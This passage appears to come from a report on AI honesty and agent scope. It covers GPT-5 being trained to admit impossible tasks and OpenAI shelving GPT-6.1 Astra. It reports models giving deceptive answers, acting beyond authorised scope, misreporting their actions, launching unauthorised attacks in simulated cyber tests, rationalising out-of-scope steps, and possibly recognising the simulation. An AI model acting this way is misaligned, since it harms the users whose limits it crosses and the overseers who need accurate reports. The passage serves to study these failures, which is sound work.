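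Training can also reward the opposite behaviour. OpenAI trained GPT-5 on tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarded it for admitting that it could not complete them. Deceptive responses fell from 47% with the earlier model o3 to 17% with GPT-5 on impossible coding tasks, and from 87% to 9% on questions about missing images. Both tests closely resemble the training tasks. On AbstentionBench, a public collection of questions that a model should decline to answer, GPT-5 correctly abstained 53% of the time, compared with 44% for o3. This smaller gain suggests that GPT-5 learned to admit failure in familiar situations more than to be honest about its limits in general.

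### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026, OpenAI dropped its plan to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In internal tests, it sometimes went beyond the task the user had authorised without checking back, and it did not always report its actions accurately.

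Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the same model had made progress against "model laziness", in which a model stops before it has finished a task. Jain said it was difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles. For example, the coffee entrepreneur might ask an agent to correct her forecast, and the agent might email her subscribers to ask whether they plan to cancel. The forecast would probably improve, but she would not have wanted the agent to ask her customers that. Her intent includes limits on how the agent reaches the goal, which she may not think to write down.

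Stating the limits in the prompt does not always work either. The UK's AI Security Institute tested the earlier GPT-6 Astra in simulated cybersecurity exercises before its release. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the model carried out unauthorised attacks on simulated targets in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In some tests it continued after being told in the prompt that anything not listed was out of scope. In its reasoning, it sometimes acknowledged that an action was out of scope and then justified it as harmless or not explicitly forbidden, much like the motivated reasoning that Howe and Carroll found in a small model. OpenAI's usual safeguards were off in these tests, and the institute cautioned that the model may have behaved differently because it recognised a simulation.

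OpenAI has published no figures for GPT-6.1 Astra and said it would investigate the cause of the regression. Reinforcement learning on task scores is a plausible cause, since the agent earns the same reward for finishing a task whether or not it asked permission. Training on human preferences could have the same effect if raters see only the finished work. To separate the two, OpenAI would have to retrain the model with one reward changed and the other fixed, then test it on tasks that it can finish only by exceeding the user's authorisation.
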